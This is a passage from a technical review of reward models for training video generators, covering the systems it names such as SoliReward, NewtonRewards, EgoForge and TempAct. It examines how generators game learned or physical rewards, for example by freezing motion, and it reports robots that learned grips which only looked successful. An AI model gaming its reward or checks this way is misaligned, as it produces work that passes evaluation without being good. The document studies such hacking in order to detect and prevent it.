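In blind comparisons on 400 prompts, raters preferred LingBot-Video to all six open generators when the clip had to start from a given image. It trailed the stronger commercial generators. These models differ in size, data and training, so the comparison doesn't show what the motion reward contributed.

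### Giving good clips similar scores

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss trains a judge to score good clips above bad ones, but does not limit the gap between two good clips' scores. The judge may score some good clips much higher because of an irrelevant feature, and training on those scores then pushes the generator towards that feature. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these gaps by changing both the labels and the loss.

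Their annotators watch one clip at a time and mark it pass or fail on a single property, such as physical plausibility. Five annotators agreed on 77% of these labels, compared with 55% when they compared two clips. Much of that difference is due to chance, because random answers agree more often when there are fewer options. The agreement statistics in the paper imply that guessing would produce 55% agreement on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. After correction for chance (Fleiss's kappa), agreement was still higher for single clips, at 0.49 compared with 0.35 for comparisons.

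Any clip that passes then counts as better than any clip that fails, even if the two come from different prompts. This lets the researchers use prompts with only one clip, but the judge could learn that certain subjects usually pass. If quiet scenes rarely fail on physics, a generator could raise its score by making its scenes quieter. Judges trained on pairs from different prompts were almost exactly as accurate on held-out clips as judges trained on pairs from the same prompt (76.7% and 76.8%), but that doesn't show whether a generator would exploit such a bias.

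For two clips whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\mu\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

If the first clip passes and the second fails, $\mu$ is 1 and this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If both pass, $\mu$ is ½, and the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 when the scores are two points apart. The researchers never treat two failing clips as tied, because one may be much worse than the other.

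Bringing the scores of passing clips closer together affects GRPO differently depending on which clips are in the group. Suppose two rollouts fail and score 0, while two pass and score 3 and 8. The passing clips get advantages of +0.08 and +1.61, so the first has almost no effect on the update. If they score 5.0 and 5.5 instead, their advantages are +0.90 and +1.09. If every rollout in the group passes, bringing the scores closer together may achieve little, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which also shrinks.

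Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on several judges. The table shows VBench-2.0's human-fidelity score, the three measures it averages, and VideoReward's motion-quality score.

| Training judge | Human fidelity | Anatomy | Clothes | Identity | VideoReward motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 74.6 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward motion | 87.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 0.16 |
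| SoliReward without ties | 86.9 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 78.6 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward with ties | 90.0 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 86.0 | 0.33 |

Adding ties improved human fidelity by three points, while the two judges were almost equally accurate (77.6% and 78.3%). About four fifths of the improvement came from identity, which measures whether a person looks the same throughout the clip. As in the single-judge runs, both consistency and VideoReward's motion score could improve while a generator was losing motion, and the published results don't measure how much the generator's clips move.

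### What the spread of rewards can reveal

In *RewardDance* (September 2025), Wu, Gao and colleagues argued that larger judges resist hacking. They trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters to answer whether one output is better than a reference for the same prompt, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. They then trained the video generator Seedance 1.0 on each judge, using the judge's gradient instead of GRPO.

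People compared clips from the trained generators with clips from the original on how well they matched their prompts. The share of comparisons the trained generators won, minus the share they lost, rose steadily with the size of the judge, from 28% with the smallest to 49% with the largest. This fits the finding from language models that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. But the gains may shrink as judges grow. Lian and colleagues found that a judge with 8 billion parameters was 3.8 points more accurate than one with 1 billion on physics and deformity in clips from unfamiliar generators, while going to 14 billion added only 0.3 points.

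Wu and colleagues infer whether reward hacking occurred from how much the rewards varied during training. Late in the run, rewards still varied widely with the 26-billion-parameter judge, but the variation had almost disappeared with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter judges. They conclude that the smaller judges had led the generator to make uniform, high-scoring outputs, and that the largest had not.

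Variance is only an indirect sign of healthy training. The researchers measured it over a window of 1,000 training iterations, which mixes many prompts. If a generator has learned to freeze half of its clips and scores 0.95 on those and 0.05 on the rest, the standard deviation is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, even though half of the clips are hacked. A generator whose clips are all good and score between 0.85 and 0.95 would appear to have collapsed because its variance is low. Random judging errors also add variance.

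The reward's scale also affects its variance, because a probability compresses differences near 0 and 1. A two-point rise in the judge's underlying score might move the reward from 0.50 to 0.88 in the middle of the scale, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 near the top. A stricter judge, whose scores stay away from the top, would therefore show more variance even if it were no better at telling clips apart.

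Other researchers want less variance in some scores. Li and colleagues scored 2,000 real videos grouped by subject and preferred Qwen2.5-VL-72B to VideoReward partly because its scores varied far less, with a relative spread of 3.4 compared with up to 55.84. Lian and colleagues want clips that pass to have similar scores. These aims are compatible with Wu and colleagues' if the variance comes from real quality differences between rollouts for the same prompt. The generator can exploit variance that comes from the subject of the clip or from irrelevant differences between good clips. The total variance doesn't show which source is responsible, but human ratings of late rollouts could.

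*RewardDance* leaves motion to future work. Its human evaluations cover text alignment, so they don't show that larger judges prevent motion collapse.

### A judge for brief, local faults

Many faults in generated videos are small and short, such as a hand that deforms for a few frames, and may hardly affect an overall quality score. *CaC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a judge trained to find them. The judge scans a clip at four frames per second, marks a suspicious interval, then re-examines it at eight frames per second and draws boxes around the fault. If the second pass doesn't confirm the fault, the clip counts as normal. The reward is the probability of "normal" divided by the combined probability of "normal" and "abnormal".

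To train CaC, 50 annotators and reviewers marked the time, place and type of each fault in thousands of clips. On 1,000 new clips, half of them faulty, CaC was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the best of the other judges. It flagged 91% of the faulty clips but also 28% of the normal ones. Its recall for individual types of fault was lower, at 63% for physical violations and 41% for motion anomalies such as jitter or sudden disappearances.

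Wang and colleagues then trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B with GRPO for 120 steps. One version used the score from UnifiedReward, a general preference judge, as its reward, and another used the average of the UnifiedReward and CaC scores. Human experts checked their clips for faults.

| | Untrained | UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward and CaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a fault, according to experts | 29.0% | 24.1% | 17.3% |
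| Dynamic degree | 34.7 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Subject consistency | 94.9 | 94.7 | 97.0 |
| Imaging quality | 63.3 | 64.0 | 66.7 |

The paper's headline figure is a drop of 11.7 percentage points in the fault rate, measured from the untrained generator. Adding CaC lowered the rate from 24.1% to 17.3%, or 6.8 points. The dynamic-degree scores are consistent with a test of 72 clips, which would mean that 43 clips had substantial motion with UnifiedReward alone and 42 with CaC added. The lower fault rate therefore didn't come from a general loss of motion.

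This evidence is stronger than that for the other combined rewards, because people counted the faults and the researchers also measured movement. But the run was short, and longer training might still expose a weakness. Wang and colleagues advise against using CaC as the only objective, because a clip can be free of anomalies and still be poor. Their comparison doesn't include a generator trained on CaC alone, so it doesn't show how serious that risk is.

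For images, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) similarly adds a reward model for visual artefacts to ordinary preference rewards.

CaC's training labels cover distorted objects and people, faulty text, motion anomalies and physical violations. An effect that precedes its cause would presumably count as a physical violation, but it has no category of its own. The generator also receives one score for the whole clip, without the boxes and time intervals.

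### Measuring acceleration

Some kinds of motion follow a rule that software can check without a judge. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) introduced NewtonRewards for five of them, all with constant acceleration: free fall, horizontal throws, angled throws, and sliding down or up a ramp.

If velocity changes by the same amount $a\,\Delta t$ from each frame to the next, then

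$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,\Delta t, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t,$$

and subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$v_{t+1} - 2v_t + v_{t-1} = 0.$$

A clip doesn't come with velocities, so the researchers use optical flow $\phi_t$ as a stand-in. They penalise the residual

$$\mathcal R = \|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\|^2.$$

The optical-flow model is differentiable, so training can use the gradient of the residual directly instead of comparing rollouts with GRPO.

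A ball that falls 2, 4 and then 6 pixels in successive frames gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. A ball that accelerates upwards at the same rate also gives 0, and so does one that hangs motionless in the air, because the formula doesn't include the direction or strength of gravity.

A still video can even get a lower loss than one with correct motion, because the loss compares the flow at each pixel from frame to frame and doesn't follow the ball. When the ball's leading edge enters a pixel that was still, the flow there might go from 0 to 0 to 4, which gives a residual of 4² = 16. This penalty grows with the ball's speed, and a still video avoids it entirely.

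When Le and colleagues trained on the residual alone, they found that it drove velocities to zero and made objects disappear. They added a second term that compares features of each generated frame with those of a simulated video of the same scene:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{mass}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|z_t^{\text{gen}} - z_t^{\text{sim}}\|^2.$$

They call this mass conservation, but $z$ describes how the video looks and doesn't measure mass. A video is penalised if an object vanishes from it, because the object is still there in the simulated video.

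The next table compares versions of the generator Open-Sora, all fine-tuned on simulated videos first. Lower errors are better, and overlap runs from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Position error | Overlap with the correct object | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Residual only | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Appearance only | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
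| Both | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

A developer who relied on these averages would probably have missed the collapse. With the residual alone, velocity error was slightly lower than before training, and acceleration error was the lowest in the table. Position and overlap also improved, which is surprising if objects were freezing or vanishing. The collapse may have affected only some clips, or vanished objects may have dropped out of the averages. The evidence for freezing is the researchers' description and an example in which the object disappears.

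Using both terms gave the best results for position, overlap and velocity. It also reduced position error by 7% and acceleration error by 16% in conditions outside the training range, such as faster throws and steeper ramps. But the overlap was only 0.127, so generated objects were still mostly in the wrong place. The second term also limits the method to training scenes that have a simulated version, and an ordinary prompt about a kitchen or a street has none.

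### Measuring a reconstructed body

*PHYMOTION* (2026), published in May, applies physical measurements to people. Software reconstructs a person's body in three dimensions from the clip and transfers the motion to a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The reward is the average of three scores:

- The kinematic score drops if joints turn too fast or too far, or if parts of the body pass through each other.
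- The contact score drops if feet slide, sink into the floor or float, or if the body is off balance.
- The dynamic score drops if the motion would need implausibly large forces or an unusual amount of effort.

This can catch errors in clips that look convincing. In one example, a baseball pitch looks normal, but the reconstructed body would need excessive force at the joints to perform it. People compared 1,200 pairs of clips on body structure, balance and naturalness, and the reward agreed with them 80% of the time on average. Other automated measures typically agreed 50 to 66% of the time. The two clips in each pair came from different generators, so the test doesn't show how well the reward ranks rollouts from a single generator.

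Training on the reward raised the model's score by 68 Elo points in blind human comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Unlike NewtonRewards, the method doesn't need a simulated reference video for each prompt, so it can be used with many kinds of human action.

A generator could still score well on these formulas by showing a person standing upright and motionless. With no fast joints, sliding feet or large forces, the video should get a nearly perfect result on all three measures. The paper suggests watching for one score that rises at the expense of the others, but standing still would raise all three together. Severe freezing seems unlikely in this run, because the training penalizes diverging from the original generator and people rated the trained generator's motion as more natural. A longer run with a weaker penalty would be a harder test of whether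 the generator learns to freeze.

Physical measurements also depend on learned models to interpret the video. NewtonRewards needs an optical-flow model, and *PHYMOTION* needs a model that reconstructs bodies. The reconstructed figure always has two arms, for instance, so the measurement could omit a third arm that appears in the video. A generator could learn to exploit such errors just as it exploits a judge's.

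### What a check on causes would need

Learned judges can score any property that a developer can describe, including causality, but their mistakes are still part of the reward. Physical measurements avoid these mistakes, but so far apply to little beyond falls, throws, ramps and human bodies.

Neither measured reward would detect that the cup moves too early. *PHYMOTION* checks how feet touch the floor but not how hands touch objects, so the person reaching for the cup could get a full score. The NewtonRewards residual penalises the start of any movement, because the object's velocity changes from zero, so it penalises the cup's slide whether or not the hand has touched the cup first.

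A direct check would compare the times of the two events:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\ t_{\text{touch}} - t_{\text{move}}).$$

For the early-moving cup, the penalty is 0.2 seconds. Computing it would require software that can track the cup and the fingers and detect contact to within a few frames. It would also require knowing that the hand is the only possible cause of the motion. A simulator can provide that information, but in an open scene the cup might slide because someone off-screen bumped the table. A clip in which the cup never moves would receive no penalty.

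## Two systems trained on judges of temporal order and causality, and their checks

Developers who want a video generator to respect cause and effect in ordinary scenes still have to rely on a VLM's ratings. Two systems from 2026 train on such ratings and have published checks. *EgoForge* uses a VLM's causality score as a reward and has the larger set of checks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a temporal-order score as a reward in *TempAct* and asked people to judge order directly. People rated both systems' clips more highly after training, so severe reward hacking is unlikely. But neither group checked whether its judge's score falls when an effect comes before its cause and nothing else changes.

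### A reward for visible causes

*EgoForge* generates ten-second first-person videos of tasks such as pouring a drink. It starts from one frame, an instruction and, optionally, a picture of the scene from another viewpoint. The researchers first fine-tuned the open generator Wan2.2-5B on 13,000 real clips. They then trained it on four rewards, each worth up to two points:

| Reward | What it adds together | Who or what scores it |
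|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | Completing the task; matching a picture of the goal | GPT-5.5 |
| Scene consistency | Keeping the original surroundings; copying nothing from the goal picture's surroundings | GPT-5.5 |
| Temporal causality | Plausible physics; causal logic | GPT-5.5 |
| Perceptual fidelity | Three measures of similarity to real video (PSNR, LPIPS and FVD) | Software |

The physics score covers momentum, gravity and whether objects persist. The causal-logic score requires a visible cause before each change. In the paper's example, a hand grasps an object before the object moves, so the cup that slides too early breaks this rule.

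GPT-5.5's prompt is looser. It allows a causal-logic score of 0.7 to 1.0 if "all or most actions have clear visible causes". In a clip where someone reaches for a cup, lifts it and puts it down, the early slide affects only one action, so the clip could still score 0.7. If the four rewards count equally, causal logic makes up an eighth of the total, and a drop from 1.0 to 0.7 lowers the total by less than 4% of the maximum. GPT-5.5 also works from sampled frames, and it would need about 50 from a ten-second clip to be certain that one shows the early slide.

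It is also unclear which judge trained the published generator. The current version of the paper names GPT-5.5 as the judge, but OpenAI released that model on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and the paper's first version, from March, reports identical results on all seven metrics. Retraining would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly, so the published results probably come from an earlier judge. If so, the checks on GPT-5.5 don't test the judge that trained this generator.

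### One round of rollouts or many

For each of 2,000 conditions (a starting frame with its instruction), the system generates six rollouts and scores them. It then converts each total reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac12\left[1 + \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{R-\mu}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $Z$ are the mean and standard deviation of the six rewards. A rollout one standard deviation or more above the mean gets 1, an average one gets ½, and one that is far below gets 0. Training moves the generator towards rollouts above ½ and away from those below. Like GRPO, this method divides by the spread of the group's scores.

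The update steers towards a reweighted version of the generator that made the rollouts,

$$\pi^+(x) = \frac{r(x)}{\bar r}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(x),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r$, usually about ½. In this target, even a clip with the top score is only about twice as common as before. (The actual change can be larger, because the method has a strength setting that lets it overshoot the target.)

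Appendix D of *EgoForge* describes the generator $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the frozen first-stage model, while Figure 3 shows the system refreshing it during training. The difference affects how hard the training tested the judge. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is frozen, GPT-5.5 scored 12,000 rollouts, all from a generator that had never trained on GPT-5.5's scores. Suppose the judge overrates a flaw that appears in one rollout in 1,000, or about 12 in total. The target would roughly double the share of such rollouts, to two in 1,000. The share would then stop rising, because no new rollouts come in.

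With a refreshed model, the share could keep growing from round to round, like the share of frozen clips in the earlier example. The judge would also have to score kinds of clips that the first-stage model never made.

The frozen version seems more likely, because Appendix D is the more detailed account and its total of 12,000 matches a single round. If so, the training was more like selection from a fixed generator than like GRPO, and the good results provide little evidence about whether the judge would remain reliable in a longer run with fresh rollouts.

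### Do other judges agree?

The researchers had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL 235B score the same 300 generated clips, six for each of 50 conditions. GPT-5.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with Gemini's and 0.78 with Qwen's.

The intraclass correlation for a single judge was only 0.60. But the Pearson correlations between the judges averaged 0.77, which implies that more than half of the shortfall from perfect reliability comes from some judges scoring higher overall than others, a difference that normalising removes. Averaging all three judges raised the reliability to 0.82, though training used only one.

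These correlations pool clips from 50 conditions, so they don't show how well the judges agree within a group. All three judges picked the same best rollout from a group 81.4% of the time, compared with less than 3% for random choices.

That figure is hard to interpret. With 50 conditions, 40 matches would give 80% and 41 would give 82%, so it must come from some other count. It is also surprisingly high. If the judges' scores within a group were normally distributed and correlated at about 0.8, all three would pick the same winner about half the time at most. Perhaps most groups contained one rollout clearly better than the rest. Agreement on an obvious winner would show little about whether the judges agree on the other five, whose scores also affect the update.

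All three judges received the same frames and prompt, so these figures can't reveal errors the judges share. The researchers give one correlation for each pair of judges and none for causality alone. They don't name the generator that made the 300 clips. If it was the first-stage model, the figures don't measure how well the judges agree on clips made after training.

The researchers also repeated the training with Qwen3-VL as the judge instead of GPT-5.5. This kept about 85% of the improvement in FVD, a distance between the statistics of generated and real videos, and about 81% of the improvement in DINO-Score, which compares generated frames with real ones. The gains therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of GPT-5.5. But both runs used the same perceptual-fidelity reward, which includes FVD itself, and any weakness the two VLMs share would affect both.

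### Removing the causality reward

The next table compares versions of the generator. Flow error is the squared difference in optical flow between the generated clip and the real one. Lower is better for flow error and FVD, and higher is better for DINO-Score.

| Version | Flow error | FVD | DINO-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 3.92 | 218.72 | 58.92 |
| Rewards shuffled among rollouts | 4.21 | 229.55 | 58.47 |
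| Best of six rollouts, no further training | 3.26 | 196.44 | 60.04 |
| Trained without temporal causality | 3.70 | 213.25 | 60.78 |
| Trained without perceptual fidelity | 3.48 | 204.13 | 60.32 |
| Trained on all four rewards | 2.83 | 182.25 | 61.25 |

Shuffling the rewards made the generator slightly worse than the first-stage model, so the gains came from the scores rather than extra training. Picking the best of six rollouts, without further training, achieved 61% of the improvement in flow error. The judge and the similarity measures together therefore rank rollouts usefully, at least by these metrics.

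Removing the causality reward erased 80% of the generator's improvement in flow error, more than removing any other reward did. This is good evidence that the causality reward affects how things move, but weaker evidence about causes, because flow error measures how closely the movement matches one real clip. A cup that slides early raises the error, but so does a hand that takes a different path to the cup. The physics score alone might also explain the result, because the researchers removed it together with the causal-logic score. Removing any one of the four rewards erased more than half of the improvement, which suggests that the rewards overlap a good deal.

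### Metrics outside the reward

*EgoForge* also cites improvements on metrics outside the reward as evidence against reward hacking. The researchers sensibly exclude PSNR, LPIPS and FVD, which are part of the reward, and use flow error, DINO-Score, SSIM (a measure of structural similarity) and CLIP-Score (a measure of how well the video matches its text).

Three of these four metrics compare the generated clip with the real one, as PSNR and LPIPS do. Training that brings the pixels closer to the real clip will usually improve SSIM too. When the researchers trained without the perceptual-fidelity reward, 40% of the improvement in flow error and about a third of that in SSIM remained. So the outside metrics add some information beyond the pixel comparisons, but they are less independent than they appear.

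In the main results, the picture from another viewpoint comes from the end of the clip and may reveal the outcome. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a picture from the start, training still lowered flow error from 4.03 to 2.94, so the benefit doesn't depend on seeing the outcome in advance.

Flow error is a poor check against motion collapse. Suppose an object in the real clip moves four pixels per frame. If the generated object moves just as fast but in the wrong place, the squared error is 16 where the real object is and 16 where the generated one is, for a total of 32. If the generated object stays still, the total is only 16. A generator could therefore lower its flow error by moving things less.

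Another check makes widespread freezing unlikely. The researchers replaced each generator's instruction with one for an incompatible action and measured how much less the clip matched the original instruction. The match dropped by 4.21 points for the first-stage model and by 7.62 points after training on the rewards. A generator that produced mostly frozen clips would probably have responded less to the new instruction.

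### What the human ratings measured

Twenty annotators rated clips for 25 prompts on a five-point scale, without knowing which system had made each one. The trained generator beat the first-stage model on all four qualities compared. This is the strongest evidence against severe reward hacking, because the annotators rated the clips independently of GPT-5.5.

The smallest gain was 0.23 points, for smooth motion. A gain this small is uncertain with only 25 prompts. If it varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.43.

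The researchers compare the temporal-causality reward with these smooth-motion ratings and report a Spearman correlation of 0.71. The Kendall correlation is 0.56, which means that the judge and the annotators put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. That is respectable agreement, but the ratings measure a different property from temporal causality. The March version described smooth motion as the "temporal consistency and fluidity of subject movement", while the current version labels the same ratings physical plausibility. A cup that slides smoothly but too early deserves a high rating under the first description, though a careful annotator might mark it down under the second. Neither description mentions causes. The description matters because Zhan and colleagues found that people can rate the same clips very differently for smoothness and for plausibility.

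Differences between generators may also account for much of the correlation. The human study covered several systems, whose average ratings for smooth motion ranged from 3.07 for Cosmos to 4.25 for *EgoForge*. The paper doesn't state whether the 0.71 pools clips from all of them. It can't have been computed from the systems' averages, because a Spearman correlation across four or five systems with no ties must be a multiple of 0.1.

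If the researchers did pool the clips, the agreement within one generator could be much lower. Suppose half of the variation in both sets of scores comes from differences between generators, and the judge and the annotators agree perfectly about those. With a correlation of $w$ among clips from the same generator, the pooled correlation is roughly

$$0.5 + 0.5w.$$

A pooled figure of 0.71 then corresponds to a $w$ of only 0.42. If the researchers instead used only the 25 clips from the trained generator, the 95% interval around 0.71 would be about 0.44 to 0.86. In either case, the human study had one clip per prompt from each system, while training depends on ranking six rollouts for the same prompt.

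General quality could explain some of the agreement too. People who like a clip tend to rate it highly on everything, and a VLM may do the same. The researchers correlated each reward only with its matching human rating, with correlations from 0.71 for temporal causality to 0.79 for goal completion. It would help to know whether the causality reward tracks smooth motion more closely than, say, object fidelity. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5's separate scores may mostly reflect one overall judgment of the clip.

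### A still picture of the goal

To test one shortcut, the researchers manually made a still video that repeated the goal picture for the whole clip, showing the right outcome without any action. It scored 0.82 for matching the goal picture but only 0.21 for temporal causality and 0.30 for scene consistency. Its combined reward was 0.44, well below the median of 0.68 for generated rollouts. A clip like this would normally score below the others in its group, so training would discourage it.

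This was a fairly easy test of the judge. The goal picture can come from another viewpoint and show different surroundings, so a still copy of it can fail on scene consistency regardless of motion. The generator also receives the first frame as its starting point, so training is unlikely to produce a clip consisting only of the goal picture.

In other experiments, generators more often froze or nearly froze the starting scene. A still copy of the first frame would keep the surroundings and break no law of physics. Suppose it scored 1.0 for scene consistency, 0.5 for temporal causality (full marks for physics and none for causal logic), 0.1 for the goal and 0.6 for fidelity. With equal weights, its reward would be 0.55, which is below the median but above the reward for the goal picture.

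A more serious shortcut for causality is a clip in which everything is right except the cause. For example, a hand approaches a cup, the cup moves before the hand touches it, and the cup ends up in the right place. If this clip scored 0.9 on the other three rewards and 0.5 on temporal causality, its total would be 0.80, well above the median, and training would reinforce it in many groups. These scores are invented, but GPT-5.5 could produce real ones in minutes by scoring an edited clip.

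Any list of shortcuts that researchers think of will also miss some that emerge in training. The robots that Schroeder and colleagues trained on GPT-5 learned grips that only looked successful, which nobody had designed in advance. One way to find such shortcuts is to have people look for errors in the trained generator's highest-scoring clips.

### TempAct's reward for order

TempAct works with two generators that make a video in successive chunks, Self-Forcing and LongLive. A small language model called the planner splits the prompt into steps, such as digging a hole and then dropping an acorn into it, and the generator receives one step at a time. Wang and colleagues trained the planner and the generator with reinforcement learning for 300 to 400 updates, sampling four plans for each prompt and eight videos for each plan.

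The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B. It scores each video from sampled frames, and the system combines the scores as follows:

$$R_{\text{video}} = 0.2\,S_{\text{frames}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{order}} + 0.1\,(S_{\text{physics}} + S_{\text{consistency}} + S_{\text{prompt}}).$$

This makes up 85% of the planner's reward, and a language model's rating of the written plan supplies the rest. Temporal order therefore counts directly for 17% of the reward. Wang and colleagues included the other criteria so that training couldn't improve temporal order while ruining the picture or producing videos that don't match the prompt.

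The extra criteria offer less protection than six separate judges would, because one model produces all the scores in a single response. In a sample response from the paper, for example, the judge scores a video whose prompt asks for a squirrel that drops an acorn into a hole and covers it. By the seventh of ten frames, the acorn has disappeared. According to the response, no frame shows the drop and the judge inferred it from the disappearance, yet the scores for order and physics are both 9 out of 10. The squirrel may have dropped the acorn between two frames, but the frames could look the same if the acorn had simply vanished.

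The combined score for this video is 0.85. If the judge had given 3 for order instead of 9 and changed nothing else, the score would still have been 0.73.

The generator's reward is 60% for carrying out the current step and 40% for appearance, as scored by PickScore, both measured just after each change of step. It includes no score for order, yet training the generator accounted for most of the improvement. The average score across the benchmark's two sets of prompts, as judged by Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 0.342 to 0.362 when only the planner was trained, to 0.390 when only the generator was trained, and to 0.418 when both were trained.

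The researchers also tried rewarding the generator with the full-video score, which does include order. This is the only experiment here that directly rewarded a generator for order across the whole clip. The average score fell from 0.34 to 0.313, even though the same judge supplied the reward and did the scoring. They conclude that one score for a whole video is too coarse to guide changes to a short stretch of it.

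### TempAct's gains under two judges and with people

Wang and colleagues tested the complete system on 100 simple prompts with one or two steps and 100 hard prompts with three or four. They scored the videos with Qwen3-VL-8B and also with Gemini-3-Flash, which was not used in training. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Generator | Judge | Simple prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
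| Self-Forcing | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.414 → 0.500 | 0.269 → 0.336 |
| Self-Forcing | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.485 → 0.538 | 0.431 → 0.473 |
| LongLive | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.411 → 0.508 | 0.314 → 0.352 |
| LongLive | Gemini-3-Flash | 0.521 → 0.579 | 0.481 → 0.512 |

Scores rose in all eight comparisons. The average gain was 0.072 with the training judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.046 with Gemini, about two thirds as much. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from exploiting Qwen. Some of the extra gain under Qwen may come from its particular errors, though the two judges may also use the scale differently.

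These are combined scores, with the same weights as in training, so only a fifth of each comes directly from order, and the paper doesn't give the order score separately. A general improvement in appearance could also raise the combined scores, but there is little sign of one, since the VBench total went from 80.07 to 79.99 for Self-Forcing and from 79.55 to 79.97 for LongLive. The results don't include dynamic degree, so a modest loss of movement could have gone unnoticed.

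The penalty for moving away from the original generator seems to have helped. When the researchers removed it, the average fell from 0.390 to 0.375 and PickScore fell from 20.6 to 20.2. Training the planner on the video score alone slightly lowered VideoReward's text-alignment score, a metric outside the reward, from −0.03 to −0.06. Adding the rating of the written plan raised it to −0.04.

The human study used a better question than the one for *EgoForge*. For 100 prompts per generator, people compared a video from TempAct with one from the corresponding baseline and chose which better preserved the requested order and progression of actions, or called a tie. They chose TempAct substantially more often with both generators.

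The researchers checked the judges against these choices, counting scores within 0.03 of each other as a tie. Gemini agreed with people on 81% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-8B on 76%. Half of these clips came from generators already trained on Qwen's scores, so this is one of the few measurements of agreement after optimisation.

Every pair compared TempAct with its baseline, so a judge could often agree with people just by recognising which generator made each video. The most informative pairs are those in which people preferred the baseline. If Qwen3-VL-8B still favoured TempAct in most of them, it would be overrating the generator it was used to train.

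People also judged only temporal order, not causality. A video in which the cup slides a fifth of a second before the hand arrives still follows the prompt "a hand pushes a cup across the table", and someone comparing the order of whole actions might well accept it.

### Tests that neither group ran

The most useful missing tests need only edited copies of existing rollouts. In the first, researchers would play rollouts backwards or swap two neighbouring actions, then compare the judge's order or causality score for the edited copy with its score for the original. The frame-shuffling test showed that many judges do little better than chance on such edits, and neither *EgoForge* nor TempAct reports how well its own judge does on them.

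To test whether the causality judge requires a cause at all, researchers could erase the hand from a clip so that the cup moves by itself. To test whether it requires the cause to come first, they could start the cup's motion a fifth of a second early. The 300 rollouts that GPT-5.5 has already scored would be enough for either test, because preferring the original in 60% of 300 pairs would put the judge more than three standard errors above chance.

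Edited clips can't show what happens as training continues. To find out, people would have to mark causal errors in several rollouts per prompt, from checkpoints along the run, without knowing which checkpoint each rollout came from. The same labels would show whether the judge can rank rollouts from the same prompt, which neither human study tested.

The table lists these checks with those that the two groups ran.

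| Check | Failure it would detect | *EgoForge* | TempAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have other judges score the same clips | One judge has unusual preferences | Yes | Not as a correlation |
| Score the trained generator with an unused judge | Gains exist only for the training judge | No | Yes |
| Train again on another judge | The result depends on one judge | Yes | No |
| Shuffle the rewards among rollouts | Extra training causes the gains | Yes | No |
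| Remove the order or causality score | That score has no effect | Yes, together with physics | No |
| Use metrics outside the reward | Other qualities get worse | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the amount of movement | Motion collapse | No | No |
| Give an incompatible instruction | The generator ignores instructions | Yes | No |
| Score a still picture of the goal | The outcome alone earns a high reward | Yes | No |
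| Score a still copy of the first frame | Doing nothing earns a high reward | No | No |
| Have people compare clips from before and after training | People see no improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Have people judge order | The order score doesn't match what people see | No | Yes |
| Have people judge causality | The causality score doesn't match what people see | No | No |
| Compare judge and people on rollouts for one prompt | The judge can't rank the clips that training compares | No | No |
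| Reverse or reorder rollouts | The judge overlooks the order of events | No | No |
| Erase a cause or move an effect earlier | The judge overlooks missing or late causes | No | No |
| Have people label clips from successive checkpoints | Over-optimisation | No | No |
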